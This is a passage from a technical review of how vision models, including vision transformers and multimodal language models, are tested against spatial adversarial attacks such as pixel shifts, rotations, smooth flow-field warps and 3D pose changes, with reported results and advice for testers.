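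Vision transformers subsample more abruptly than convolutional networks, which they have replaced in many uses. A typical one cuts the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, turns each patch into a vector and adds a code for its position. A one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) tested all 169 whole-pixel shifts of up to 6 pixels in each direction on XCiT-Small, a transformer that also has convolutional layers. A random shift left 91.4% of its ImageNet predictions unchanged, but under the worst shift its accuracy fell from 82.0% to 70.9%.

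They then built a version that filters out fine detail before each subsampling step and has no position codes. Under the same search, its accuracy fell only from 81.8% to 81.3%. The two models are about equally accurate on unshifted images, so this is good evidence that aliasing causes most of the loss, although the new version differs in several ways.

These were cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave on one side return on the other. When a camera moves, however, a strip of the scene leaves the frame and a new strip enters. Michaeli and Soudry also tested this kind of shift, and an ordinary vision transformer lost more accuracy than XCiT, Swin or CvT, three designs that build in some of the structure of convolutional networks. The ordinary transformer did better than all three with shifts of a fraction of a pixel, so a ranking of architectures by "shift robustness" depends on the type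 of shift tested.

Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested models trained on very large datasets against realistic shifts. OpenCLIP was trained on about two billion captioned images, and DINOv2 on unlabeled images. Shifman and Weiss resized each of 1,000 ImageNet images to 256 × 256, cut out a 224 × 224 window and moved the window. The table gives the share of images that kept the same predicted label, whether it was right or wrong.

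| Model | 1 pixel, random | 1 pixel, worst | 9 pixels, random | 9 pixels, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.50% | 86.45% | 91.60% | 69.78% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 97.92% | 94.35% | 96.33% | 85.65% |
| OpenCLIP | 94.44% | 85.37% | 90.54% | 65.25% |
| DINOv2 | 97.60% | 93.45% | 95.87% | 84.16% |

For OpenCLIP, random 9-pixel shifts changed about one label in ten, but an attacker who could choose the shift changed more than one in three. OpenCLIP did no better than a ResNet-50, so training on billions of images evidently didn't remove the problem. However, Shifman and Weiss tested OpenCLIP by classifying each image by its nearest neighbours among labelled images. People usually use a CLIP-type model by comparing the image with written labels, which might give different results.

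Shifman and Weiss also report that a one-pixel shift significantly changes the representation of about 40% of test images. To measure this, they used the model's internal vector to find the most similar of 1,300 images in the same class, and checked whether the shifted image retrieved the same one as the original. For DINOv2, the worst one-pixel shift changed the retrieved image 38% of the time but changed the label less than 7% of the time.

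### Global search with GeoRobust

A fine grid soon requires too many queries as the number of parameters grows. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduces GeoRobust, a tool that concentrates its queries where they are most likely to help it find the lowest margin. The margin is the model's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any wrong label, so the model is wrong when the margin is negative.

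GeoRobust uses an older optimisation method called DIRECT, short for "dividing rectangles". With rotation alone and a limit of 30 degrees, it works like this:

1. Query the middle of the range, 0 degrees.
2. Split the range into thirds and query the middles of the two outer thirds, −20 and 20 degrees.
3. Select the intervals that could still contain the lowest margin. A wide interval qualifies because so much of it is unexplored, and a narrow one only if its margin is already low.
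4. Split the selected intervals into thirds, query the new middles and repeat.

Every interval gets split eventually, so the search cannot get stuck on one low peak as gradient ascent does. With several parameters, the search splits boxes instead of intervals. GeoRobust selects more boxes per round than plain DIRECT, because a graphics processor can evaluate a batch of images in about the same time as one.

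The search converges on the true worst case if the margin is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that some constant K limits how fast it can change. One could also use K to prove that an interval is safe. Suppose the margin at 20 degrees is 0.5 and K is 0.04 per degree. The margin then cannot fall below 0.5 − 10 × 0.04 = 0.1 between 10 and 30 degrees, so no angle in that interval fools the model. If K were 0.06, the bound would be −0.1 and the interval would need another split.

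For a large network, nobody knows K exactly. GeoRobust estimates it as the steepest slope between the points it has already queried, and labels an image "verified" if the resulting bound is positive. The bound is an estimate and not a strict certificate, because the margin could drop more steeply between two queried points.

As an attack, GeoRobust is fast and about as strong as a large grid search. Wang and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 with 74% accuracy on ImageNet, allowing rotations up to 20 degrees, shifts up to 22.4 pixels and scaling up to 10%. GeoRobust and grid search both reduced accuracy to 46%, and random search, which takes a few lines of code, reduced it to 49%. With rotation alone, all three methods reduced it to 58%. GeoRobust took 2.4 seconds per image with one parameter and 4.5 seconds with four.

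Wang and colleagues then ran GeoRobust on 18 ImageNet models with all the transformations combined. Eight of them are shown here.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Original accuracy | Accuracy under attack | "Verified" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 22 | 64.4% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 78.4% | 54.0% | 31.1% |
| Swin | 88 | 80.2% | 34.6% | 13.2% |
| ViT, 32-pixel patches | 88 | 75.6% | 23.4% | 19.0% |
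| ViT, 16-pixel patches | 86 | 81.4% | 41.2% | 34.2% |
| Large ViT, 16-pixel patches | 300 | 83.4% | 49.2% | 40.2% |
| BEiT | 65 | 83.8% | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Large BEiT | 230 | 85.6% | 65.6% | 58.2% |

The ViT, BEiT and Swin models are vision transformers. The difference between the last two columns is the share of images for which GeoRobust neither found a failure nor estimated that none exists. For ResNet-50, this share is 23% of the test set.

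Wang and colleagues conclude that models with more parameters are more robust. This holds within the ViT and BEiT families, but ResNet-50 kept higher accuracy under attack than a ViT with more than eleven times as many parameters. The models also differ in architecture and training, so the table cannot isolate the effect of size. The two smaller ViTs are a closer match, and the one with larger patches did much worse, as one would expect if abrupt subsampling lowers accuracy under attack.

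### A landing system under camera roll

The landing system that Theau and Ducoffe tested outputs a position in metres instead of a label, so they replaced the classifier's margin with a safety margin, defined as 1,000 metres minus the position error. They ran GeoRobust, random search and a gradient attack with an adaptive step size on 100 runway images.

With camera roll alone, the gradient attack did no better than random search, and when contrast could also vary, it did worse. GeoRobust found the most failures at every roll limit. With roll up to 10 degrees and contrast between 0.7 and 1.4 times normal, the gradient attack's median position error levelled off at about 500 metres, while GeoRobust's passed 1,000 metres within two seconds of computation. This suggests that gradient attacks also struggle against models other than image classifiers and when the step size is not fixed.

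A change of solver may have confounded the result. The usual solver, which turns runway corners into a position, has no gradient, so Theau and Ducoffe used a differentiable one for the gradient attack. The two solvers had similar median errors on the network's predictions (201 and 238 metres), and they conclude that the change does not explain the result. But the differentiable solver's mean relative error was 58.6%, against a median of 6.8%, so it was badly wrong on some images and may have misdirected the attack there.

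Within about 2,600 metres of the runway, GeoRobust broke the system on more than 90% of images with rolls of up to about 15 degrees. Farther out, it needed about 30 degrees. Theau and Ducoffe count missing the runway altogether as a failure and score it as an error of 5,000 metres.

Their claims about safe regions need more caution. They report that within ten rounds GeoRobust cut the area that could contain the worst case by over 80%, and they describe the discarded part as mathematically safe. But the measured area is only the boxes currently selected for splitting. As Wang and colleagues explain, DIRECT eventually returns to every other box, so leaving a box out of one round does not prove that it is safe. The convergence guarantee also requires the error to be continuous, and the fixed penalty for a missed runway makes it jump.

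### Rotations and current multimodal models

A 90-degree rotation can disrupt an image model that tolerates shifts. *What DINO saw* (2026) tests DINOv2 on segmentation, which means assigning a class to each part of an image. The average overlap between predicted and true regions, where 1 is perfect, was 0.762 on upright images, 0.760 after what appears to be a cyclic shift and 0.456 after a 90-degree rotation. The test used one fixed shift and one fixed rotation, with no search for a worst case.

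Positional encodings can't fully explain why transformers are hard to make robust to rotation, although *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) gives them as the reason. In *What DINO saw*, the score of a variant labelled as having no positional encodings fell just as far, from 0.757 to 0.436. Rotation also turns the contents of every patch, and most training photographs are upright.

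Multimodal language models have trouble identifying how an image has been rotated. *RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models whether photographs had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The models nearly always recognised upright images, and several did well on upside-down ones, but none could reliably tell 90 degrees from 270. GPT-4o was right on 69% of images at 90 degrees and 19% at 270, whereas the human raters averaged over 97% at every angle. These results don't measure robustness to spatial attacks, because a model could get the angle wrong and still name every object correctly.

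In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) asked models questions about images, repeated the questions after small changes to the images and counted how often the answer changed. The changes included eight cyclic sideways shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations by 30 degrees in each direction, on a canvas large enough to keep the whole picture. The table reports the average over all altered copies separately from the share of images for which at least one copy changed the answer.

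| Model | Shifts: average | Shifts: at least once | Rotations: average | Rotations: at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 19% | 8% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% | 8% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 17% | 8% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8% | 24% | 14% | 30% |

The two large commercial models were no steadier than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, although Rosenfeld and colleagues tested them on only 560 images. A changed answer can correct an earlier mistake, or it can be right for the altered picture, since some questions, such as whether a squirrel is climbing up, depend on how the picture is turned. Rosenfeld and colleagues also report that GPT-4o's answer changed at least once on 93% of images across all their alterations, but nearly all of that comes from red text laid over the picture, so the figure is weak evidence about spatial robustness.

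The "at least once" columns report worst-case results, but from very small searches. If 2% of the allowed rotations change a model's answer on some image, two tries have a 4% chance of finding one. In tests by Engstrom and colleagues, going from 10 tries to a grid of 775 lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 20% to 3%. The 15% and 16% rates for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash under rotation are therefore best read as lower limits on how often a determined attacker could change those models' answers. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their successors may behave differently. Evidence on other multimodal models is even more limited. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) tests Gemma-3 with a fixed set of rotations and grades its descriptions with four qualitative labels.

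## Searching for the worst smooth warp

Gradient ascent is a poor way to find the worst rotation, but it works well on flow fields, which have two adjustable numbers for every pixel. This freedom also lets the search scramble the picture beyond recognition, so flow attacks must keep neighbouring pixels together or limit how far each one moves.

### How stAdv works

Xiao and colleagues designed stAdv as a targeted white-box attack. It repeats these steps:

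1. For each pixel of the new image, take its displacement (Δu, Δv) and read the original image at the displaced position, with bilinear interpolation.
2. Run the classifier on the result and measure how far the target label trails the best other label.
3. Add a penalty for neighbouring pixels that move differently.
4. Adjust all the displacements to lower the total.

In symbols, the attack looks for the flow field f that minimises

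L_adv(x, f) + τ · L_flow(f).

The adversarial loss L_adv comes from Carlini and Wagner. If g(x′)ᵢ is the classifier's score for label i on the warped image x′, and t is the target label, then

L_adv = max( max over i ≠ t of g(x′)ᵢ − g(x′)ₜ, κ ).

Xiao and colleagues set κ to 0. If the target label scores 2 and the best other label scores 5, the loss is 3, and it falls to 0 once the two scores are equal. After that, the solver can only reduce the penalty, so it smooths the flow until the target label barely outscores the others. The finished image therefore tends to lie very close to the boundary between two labels. Rounding its pixels to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file could undo some attacks, so a tester should round before counting successes.

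The weight τ sets how much smoothness matters relative to fooling the model, and Xiao and colleagues fixed it at 0.05 in their main experiments. Their solver, L-BFGS, uses gradients from recent steps to estimate how the gradient is changing, which lets it take better steps than plain gradient descent.

### What the smoothness penalty costs

The penalty is the total variation of the flow field, which adds up the differences between neighbouring displacements:

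L_flow(f) = Σₚ Σ_q √( (Δuₚ − Δu_q)² + (Δvₚ − Δv_q)² ),

where p runs over all pixels and q over the neighbours of p. A 4 × 4 flow field has 24 pairs of horizontal or vertical neighbours. The table counts each pair once. (The formula counts it from both ends, which doubles every figure.)

| Flow field | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Every pixel reads one pixel to the left | 0 |
| One inner pixel reads one pixel to the left, the rest stay put | 4 |
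| Rotation by 10 degrees | 4.2 |
| Tear: the left half reads one pixel to the left, the right half one to the right | 8 |
| Even squeeze: displacements rise steadily from −1 in the left column to +1 in the right | 8 |
| Neighbours alternately read one pixel left and one pixel right | 48 |

A uniform shift has a penalty of zero because all the displacements are equal. The tear removes the two middle columns of the original image. The displacements in each of the four pairs that straddle the gap differ by 2, so the total penalty is 8.

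The even squeeze gets exactly the same penalty as the tear, because total variation depends on the sum of the differences and not on how the flow spreads them out. The penalty is therefore very effective at suppressing jitter, but it doesn't by itself favor a gradual squeeze over a clean tear. Squaring each difference would favor the squeeze, with a penalty of 5.3 compared with 16 for the tear.

Rotation has a high penalty because every pair of neighbouring pixels adds to it. In a 224 × 224 image, the penalty is about 1,740 for a one-degree rotation, but 448 for the same kind of tear from top to bottom. A search with this penalty is unlikely to find rotations, so a model that passes a stAdv test still needs a rotation test.

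### Results on undefended models

stAdv produced the chosen wrong label in 99.95% to 100% of attempts on three small MNIST networks. On CIFAR-10, the rate was 99.56% for a ResNet-32 and 98.84% for a wide ResNet-34. These results are from 2018, on models with no defence. They established that smooth warps can fool such networks, but they are less informative about how fragile the networks are, because stAdv has no hard limit on displacement. Given enough movement, a flow field can fool any classifier.

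The displacements were largest near the edges of objects. In a photograph of a mountain bike, nearly 90% of the flow fell on the bike, although other objects were in view. With different target labels, the pixels moved in different directions but in much the same area. Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign that edges matter for misleading classifiers. But shifting pixels changes an image mostly at edges, so any search that follows the gradient has to make its changes there, whatever features the network relies on.

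They also tried to undo the attack by replacing each pixel with the average of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. This raised accuracy on the warped images to between 59% and 80% on MNIST and to 45% and 50% on CIFAR-10. They report that the same filter restores accuracy to around 70% on FGSM images and around 80% on images from Carlini and Wagner's attack. They conclude that stAdv withstands blurring better. The CIFAR-10 results support this, but accuracy on the best MNIST model recovered to 79.71%, about the same as for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

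The blur offered almost no protection once the attacker knew about it. When Xiao and colleagues added the averaging filter to the network as an extra layer and ran stAdv on the combined model, the success rate returned to nearly 100%. Averaging is differentiable, so the attack could still compute gradients through the filter.

### Whether people notice the warp

Xiao and colleagues showed 93 online raters an original image and its warped version side by side for two seconds, then asked which looked more realistic. In 2,740 judgements, the raters chose the warped image 47.01% of the time, where 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart. If they guessed whenever they did not recognise the warped image, they recognised it in about 6% of trials. For these images, the researchers appear to have tuned τ between 0.0005 and 0.05, instead of fixing it at 0.05, to get the smallest warp that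 worked.

Two later studies gave people more time and got much less favourable results. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (Aydin, Sen and colleagues, 2021) and *SSTA* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) each set out to show that a new attack is harder to see than stAdv.

| Study | Images | Viewing | Question | Result for stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | 600 | 2 seconds | Which is more realistic? | Warped image chosen in 47.01% of trials |
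| Aydin and colleagues | 10 | No time limit | Same, or slightly distorted? | 50.51% judged "same" |
| Liu and colleagues (SSTA) | 50 | 100 seconds, with zoom | Same as the original? | Over 90% spotted |

In a study by Aydin and colleagues, people called two identical images the same 87.01% of the time, and stAdv lowered this rate by about 36 points.

The studies differed in warp strength as well as viewing time. The average LPIPS distance between original and warped image was 0.021 for Aydin and colleagues' stAdv images and 0.16 in the SSTA study, more than seven times as large. Both used ImageNet-style photographs from the same competition. The 90% figure therefore describes one strong setting of stAdv. None of the three studies asked people to name the object, so none measured how often the warp changed the correct label.

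### ADef

*ADef* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018) builds the warp from a few calculated steps instead of balancing two losses. It adapts the idea from DeepFool, a pixel-wise attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary.

Let m be the score of a wrong label minus the score of the correct one, so m is negative while the classifier is right. For each pixel p, ADef uses the chain rule to compute a vector D(p) that gives the change in m when the pixel's source position moves slightly. If the classifier were linear, a flow f would change m by the sum of D(p) · f(p) over all pixels. The smallest flow that brings m to zero, measured by the sum of squared displacements, is

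f(p) = −m · D(p) / Σ |D|².

Suppose an image has m = −2 and only two pixels matter, with D = (3, 0) and (0, 1). The sum of squares is 10, so the pixels move by (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.2). The predicted change in m is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2 = 2, which would bring m to 0.

Real classifiers are not linear, so ADef applies the warp, recalculates the step on the warped image and repeats until the label changes. It can compute steps for several wrong labels and use the step whose largest displacement is smallest. To keep the warp smooth, it blurs the flow with a Gaussian filter, then rescales it to close the same gap.

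Alaifari and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if no pixel moved more than 3 pixels. The averages below cover the successful attacks on images that the classifier labeled correctly before the attack.

| Model | Success | Largest displacement, average | Steps, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first network | 99.85% | 1.20 pixels | 7.0 |
| MNIST, second network | 99.51% | 1.08 pixels | 4.4 |
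| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 98.94% | 0.60 pixels | 4.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 99.78% | 0.56 pixels | 4.2 |

On ImageNet, where images are over 200 pixels wide, movements of about half a pixel were usually enough. These figures are better evidence of fragility than stAdv's success rates because they include the size of the warp. The two attacks' success rates are also not directly comparable, because stAdv had to reach a label chosen in advance, while ADef aimed for any wrong label on MNIST and for the second most probable label on ImageNet.

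Smoother warps that fooled the classifier were harder to find within the 3-pixel limit. On Inception-v3, the attack's success rate fell from 99.12% with no smoothing to 86.66% with a filter whose standard deviation was 4 pixels, and to 67.54% when it was 8 pixels. Alaifari and colleagues point out that the limit may be too strict for very smooth warps of large images, since these can move content further without looking distorted.

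The same limit is loose on MNIST, because 3 pixels is more than a tenth of the image's width. Some warped digits took on features of the target label, such as a 4 whose top had curved to look more like that of a 9. With a larger warp, a person might also read it as a 9.

### A hard limit on displacement

Two models can both fail against stAdv 99% of the time even if one fails at a warp of a tenth of a pixel and the other only at two pixels. The weight τ balances the adversarial loss against the smoothness penalty but does not fix the size of the warp, which varies with the image, the model and the scale of the classifier's scores. Doubling all the scores leaves every prediction unchanged, but while the target class trails, it also doubles the adversarial loss, which has the same effect as halving τ. Zhang and Wang therefore object that a smoothness penalty gives no measurable attack strength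 for comparing models.

Their alternative, with the fixed displacement limit ε already described, is close to PGD:

1. Start from a random flow field within the limit.
2. Warp the original image with the current flow and compute the gradient of the loss for every displacement.
3. Rescale each pixel's gradient vector to length 1, keeping its direction, and move the displacement a fixed distance along it.
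4. Shorten any displacement longer than ε back to ε, and repeat from step 2.

With 20 steps of 0.15 pixels and a limit of 0.3 pixels, the attack lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 95.6% to 0.1% on CIFAR-10, from 79.0% to 0.0% on CIFAR-100 (the same kind of images in 100 classes) and from 97.2% to 7.3% on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Zhang and Wang also use the attack for training, for which L-BFGS would be too slow.

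When displacements are limited to 0.3 pixels, the attack works entirely through interpolation, because rounding every displacement to the nearest whole pixel would give back the original image. Each new pixel takes at least 62% of its value from the original pixel in the same place and the rest from its neighbours. The test therefore measures sensitivity to small, uneven mixing of neighbouring pixels, and a model that passes it could still fail when an object moves by several pixels.

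### Variants for particular problems

stAdv and ADef need a new search for every image. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations*, instead train a generator network to produce a single flow field and a single noise pattern that together fool a classifier on most images. They also replace stAdv's penalty with a fixed limit on how much neighbouring displacements may differ, because the right penalty weight can change from one dataset to another and leaves the size of the distortion unclear. Their limit is a root mean square over the image, so individual pairs can exceed it, and it does nothing to restrict a uniform shift.

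Their best attack, which combined a universal warp with noise, fooled four ImageNet networks on 97.82% to 99.24% of images. Most of this success came from the noise. On GoogLeNet, noise alone fooled the network on 90.60% of images, and adding the warp raised the rate to 97.82%.

Aydin and colleagues make warps less visible by moving only the colours, because people see fine detail much better in brightness than in colour. The attack splits each image into one brightness channel and two colour channels, then warps the colour channels without needing a smoothness penalty. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded on 98.1% of images, and on 88.8% with displacements below one pixel. People judged 77.53% of the recoloured ImageNet-style images to be the same as the originals. Aydin and colleagues left out images with little colour, which made up about 15% of the CIFAR-10 test set.

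This attack doesn't move shapes, so testing with it reveals little about robustness to deformation. It is also easy to remove, since converting the image to greyscale discards everything the attack changed. However, the conversion lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 93.7% to 86.3%.

SSTA hides the warp by confining it to the main object, which a separate network finds by marking the most prominent region of the image. If the attack fails, it enlarges the region and allows slightly longer displacements. Liu and colleagues report success rates of 99.86% to 100% on five ImageNet models, two of them vision transformers (ViT and Swin). Participants judged 88.98% of the SSTA images to be unmodified. The comparison attack, stAdv, which sets no fixed limit on the flow, succeeded on 100% of images for all five models, so using transformers offered no protection against it.

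The search is harder for an attacker without gradients, because a flow field has far too many values to test one at a time. *STBA* (Liu, Lam and colleagues, 2024) queries the model with ten random flow fields around its current estimate, then moves the estimate towards those that brought the model closer to an error. A limit of 1,000 queries allows 100 such updates.

STBA also splits the image into a blurred version and the fine detail that the blur removed, and warps only the detail. On a CIFAR-10 network this succeeded on 99.4% of images within 1,000 queries, while warping only the blurred part succeeded on 31.4%. Moving pixels changes little where an image varies slowly, so the random tries are more effective on the detail. The result is no longer a true warp, because the outlines move while the soft shading stays in place. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some images show jagged distortion.

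Within 1,000 queries, STBA fooled ordinary models on 95.87% to 100% of images across four datasets. Pixel-wise black-box attacks were often nearly as successful on these models, but did much worse on models trained to resist pixel noise. The noise attacks had to stay within the kind of limit that those models had trained on, so this result doesn't show that STBA is the better search in general.

Recent work mostly uses warps with fewer parameters. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) attacks radar image classifiers by warping the images with a thin-plate spline, which moves a small set of control points and bends the rest of the image smoothly between them. A 5 × 5 grid of control points, for example, has 50 parameters to search over, compared with 100,352 in a full flow field for a 224 × 224 image. Because the spline is smooth, it cannot produce fine jitter.

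There is little evidence on current models. The newest architecture in the SSTA tests, Swin, dates from 2021. In March 2024, Liu and colleagues tried STBA on commercial image-recognition services from Google, Tencent and Baidu, using one adversarial image generated on a ResNet-152. The top labels changed on all three services, but one image isn't enough to estimate a success rate. None of the flow attacks described here has results on a multimodal language model.

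### Failures that mislead a tester

Curved lines are often the first visible sign of a warp. Zhang and colleagues found that the distortion became noticeable in images with straight lines at settings where other images still looked normal. Testers should therefore check pictures of buildings, printed text and road markings separately, because an average over natural scenes will hide the problem. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a pixel-wise attack that transforms images during its search so that the noise also works on other models. Perspective changes, which keep lines straight, gave an average success rate of 80.7%, higher than thin-plate splines or dense elastic warps at their best settings. The paper attributes this to the damage that bending does to an object's structure, though the result concerns attack success rather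 than what people see.

Blur builds up when an attack warps an already warped image. Take a row of pixels with the values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. Shifting it half a pixel to the right gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, and shifting it back gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0. The total displacement is zero, but the bright pixel has lost half its value. Zhang and Wang avoid this by adding up the displacements and warping the original only once. The basic version of ADef re-warps the image at each step, although Alaifari and colleagues note that one can apply the summed flow to the original instead.

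A single warp blurs an image slightly, and a tester can check whether that blur caused a misclassification. The tester warps the original once with the flow f and once with −f, then averages the two results. For small displacements, the opposite movements largely cancel, but the mixing of neighbouring pixels remains. If the model classifies the averaged image correctly, blur alone probably didn't cause its error on the warped one.

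Folding occurs when neighbouring pixels read the original in reverse order, so that a strip of the picture appears mirrored. Suppose that from one pixel to its right-hand neighbour Δu changes by a and Δv by c, and that from the same pixel to the one below Δu changes by b and Δv by d. The warp has folded at that point if

(1 + a)(1 + d) − bc

is negative, and has flattened the image into a line if it is zero. If two neighbours swap places, for instance, a is −2 and the expression is −1 when the other changes are zero. With a displacement limit of 0.3 pixels the expression is always positive, but a 3-pixel limit allows folds, and so does a smoothness penalty with no hard limit.

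The most serious mistake is to conclude that a model is robust because a search failed. STBA fooled one ImageNet model trained against pixel noise on 44.97% of images with 1,000 queries and on 95.64% with 10,000. A tester who stopped at 1,000 would have concluded that the model resists the attack on more than half of images. White-box searches can also make a model look robust if they stop too early, and Zhang and Wang found that their attack grew stronger with more steps. Testers should increase the number of steps until robust accuracy stops falling.

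It is safer to start the search from small random displacements than from a flow field of zeros, and to repeat it from several such starting points. With zero flow, every source position lies exactly on a pixel, where the slope of bilinear interpolation jumps.

A tester can also check the strength of the search by removing the displacement limit. Every output pixel can then read the same point of the original, which turns the picture into a flat patch of colour that no classifier can label better than by guessing. If measured accuracy stays well above chance, the search is too weak, and its results at smaller limits will overstate the model's robustness.

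## Rotating the object out of the image plane

Warping a photograph is not enough to show a solid object rotated in depth. Such views are common because objects fall over and people photograph them from above, but image classifiers get many of them wrong.

### Yaw, pitch and roll

Three angles describe an object's orientation relative to the camera. Yaw turns it about a vertical axis. Pitch tips it towards or away from the camera, about a horizontal axis that runs across the picture. Roll turns it about the camera's viewing axis, which is the same as in-plane rotation. A tester should always state the axes, because the names vary between papers. For example, *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) uses "pitch" for the in-plane angle.

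A simple camera puts a point with coordinates (X, Y, Z) at the image position (fX/Z, fY/Z), where Z is the distance along the viewing axis and f is the focal length. Roll changes X and Y but not Z. Every point in the picture therefore turns about the centre by the same angle, and resampling the photograph gives the right result, apart from any change in shading. Yaw is different. If the object's centre is at distance D, a yaw of θ moves the point sideways to

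X′ = X · cos θ + (Z − D) · sin θ.

When an object rotates out of the image plane, each point's new position in the image depends on its depth Z, which an ordinary photograph doesn't record. The photograph also has no pixels for surfaces that faced away from the camera. If a cube seen face-on from far away turns by 60 degrees, the front face shrinks to cos 60° = 0.5 of its original width, and a side face appears with sin 60° = 0.87 of that width, so about 63% of the cube's visible area was missing from the original photograph.

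A flat sign avoids both problems. Seen from far away and turned by 60 degrees, it looks half as wide and just as tall, so squeezing the image horizontally reproduces the view. Close up, the two side edges also appear to differ in height. If the sign is 1 metre wide and 2 metres away, the near edge is 1.57 metres from the camera and the far edge 2.43 metres, so the near edge looks 55% taller. A perspective warp reproduces this shape, but not the change in lighting. Past 90 degrees, the camera sees the back of the sign, which no warp can supply.

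A perspective warp is also enough when the camera rotates in place, because the same surfaces stay visible. A 3D model is needed only when the object turns or the camera moves around it.

### How a pose test works

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Obtain a 3D representation of the object.
2. Choose a pose, normally three angles and three shifts, and render it as an image.
3. Run the model and record its score for the correct label.
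4. Change the pose and repeat until the search budget runs out.
5. Check that people still recognise the object in the failures, and if possible photograph a real one in the same pose.

The 3D representation can be a mesh, which is a set of triangles with a picture pasted over them, or a neural radiance field. A radiance field is a network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. It is trained on photographs taken from known positions. To colour a pixel, the renderer samples points along the pixel's line of sight and adds up their colours, weighting each by the point's opacity times the share of light that nearer points let through. If the first point has an opacity of 0.6 and the next 0.5, their weights are 0.6 and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

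Random search works well when rendering is fast, and it estimates how often a model fails across all poses. Gradient steps are better for reaching a chosen wrong label, but they need a differentiable renderer or many extra renders. A tester who wants to reproduce failures with a real camera should search for a range of viewpoints that cause errors, because nobody can place a camera at an exact pose.

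A failure in such a test doesn't always reveal a weakness in the model. The rendered image may not look like any real object, or people may also be unable to name the object from that angle, as with a plate seen edge-on. Otherwise, the likely cause is that the pose is rare in the training data.

### Random poses of 30 objects

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, bought about 100 3D models and kept the best 30, mostly vehicles and other things found in traffic. They rendered each one on a plain grey background in three million random poses, at any angle and with the object's centre within the frame. They then ran Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, on the images. For the median object, it classified only 3.09% of poses correctly. The figure was 0.29% for a jeep and 49.88% for an umbrella.

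This is an average over random poses, not robust accuracy under a worst-case search. Alcorn and colleagues consider classifying an object in an arbitrary pose ill-posed, and they did not measure how many of the poses people could recognise. But accuracy would still be low even if people could recognise the median object in only a quarter of the poses, because the classifier would be right on at most about 12% of those.

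Some failures must also reflect an object that was too small, since the correct answers came mostly from poses close to the camera. But the same sampling procedure produced error rates of just 4% to 5% on three soccer balls, which look much alike from every side, so small size and poor rendering alone seem unlikely to explain failure rates near 97%. The exact percentage depends on the sampling. Drawing each angle uniformly over-represents poses with a pitch near 90 degrees, because yaw and roll have nearly the same effect there.

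Small rotations also caused errors. Alcorn and colleagues took 100 correctly classified poses of each object and changed one parameter at a time, trying 100 random values for each parameter. The median smallest change that caused an error was 10.31 degrees for yaw, 8.02 for pitch and 9.17 for roll. A hundred draws over a full circle lie 3.6 degrees apart on average, so the true thresholds could be somewhat lower. The starting poses were random ones that the classifier got right, and many may already have been close to failing.

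The rendering checks were thorough but not equally informative. On 36 ordinary views per object, Inception-v3 was right 83.23% of the time, compared with 77.45% on ImageNet photographs. This rules out renders that the classifier could never recognise, but Alcorn and colleagues had chosen the objects partly because it recognised them. In 56 pairs of a real photograph and a render in a matching pose, the classifier gave both the same top label 71.43% of the time. They also collected 150 misclassified photographs from the internet and rendered similar objects in the same poses. The classifier failed on 98.3% of the renders based on unusual-looking photographs, but it fails on about 97% of random renders anyway. The photographs themselves are better evidence, because they show such failures happen with real objects.

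The high transfer rates also need to be compared with error rates on random poses. AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence, and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. But AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses, so the poses that fooled Inception-v3 were hardly any harder for AlexNet than random ones. The test on YOLOv3, an object detector trained on other data, is more useful. For 13 of the objects, its accuracy was 81.03% on poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly and 24.50% on poses that had fooled Inception-v3.

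Alcorn and colleagues compared search methods by choosing 50 wrong labels per object and trying to produce each one. All runs started from the best of 300 random poses and lasted 100 steps. Gradient steps based on finite differences (rendering the object slightly to either side of its current pose) reached the chosen label in 92% of runs, random search in 78%, and gradients from a differentiable renderer in 32%. Finite differences needed two renders for each of nine parameters at every step, or 1,800 over a run, while random search used 100. This difference may explain why the result seems to contradict the finding of Engstrom and colleagues that random tries beat gradients. The differentiable renderer drew the objects slightly differently, so its result isn't strictly comparable.

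Mucsányi and colleagues classify *Strike (with) a Pose* as a white-box attack, but random search and finite differences both need only the model's outputs.

### ViewFool and ranges of viewpoints

ViewFool looks for a distribution of bad viewpoints. If v is the viewpoint, R(v) the rendered image, f the classifier, L its loss and y the correct label, the search maximises

E[L(f(R(v)), y)] + λ · H(p)

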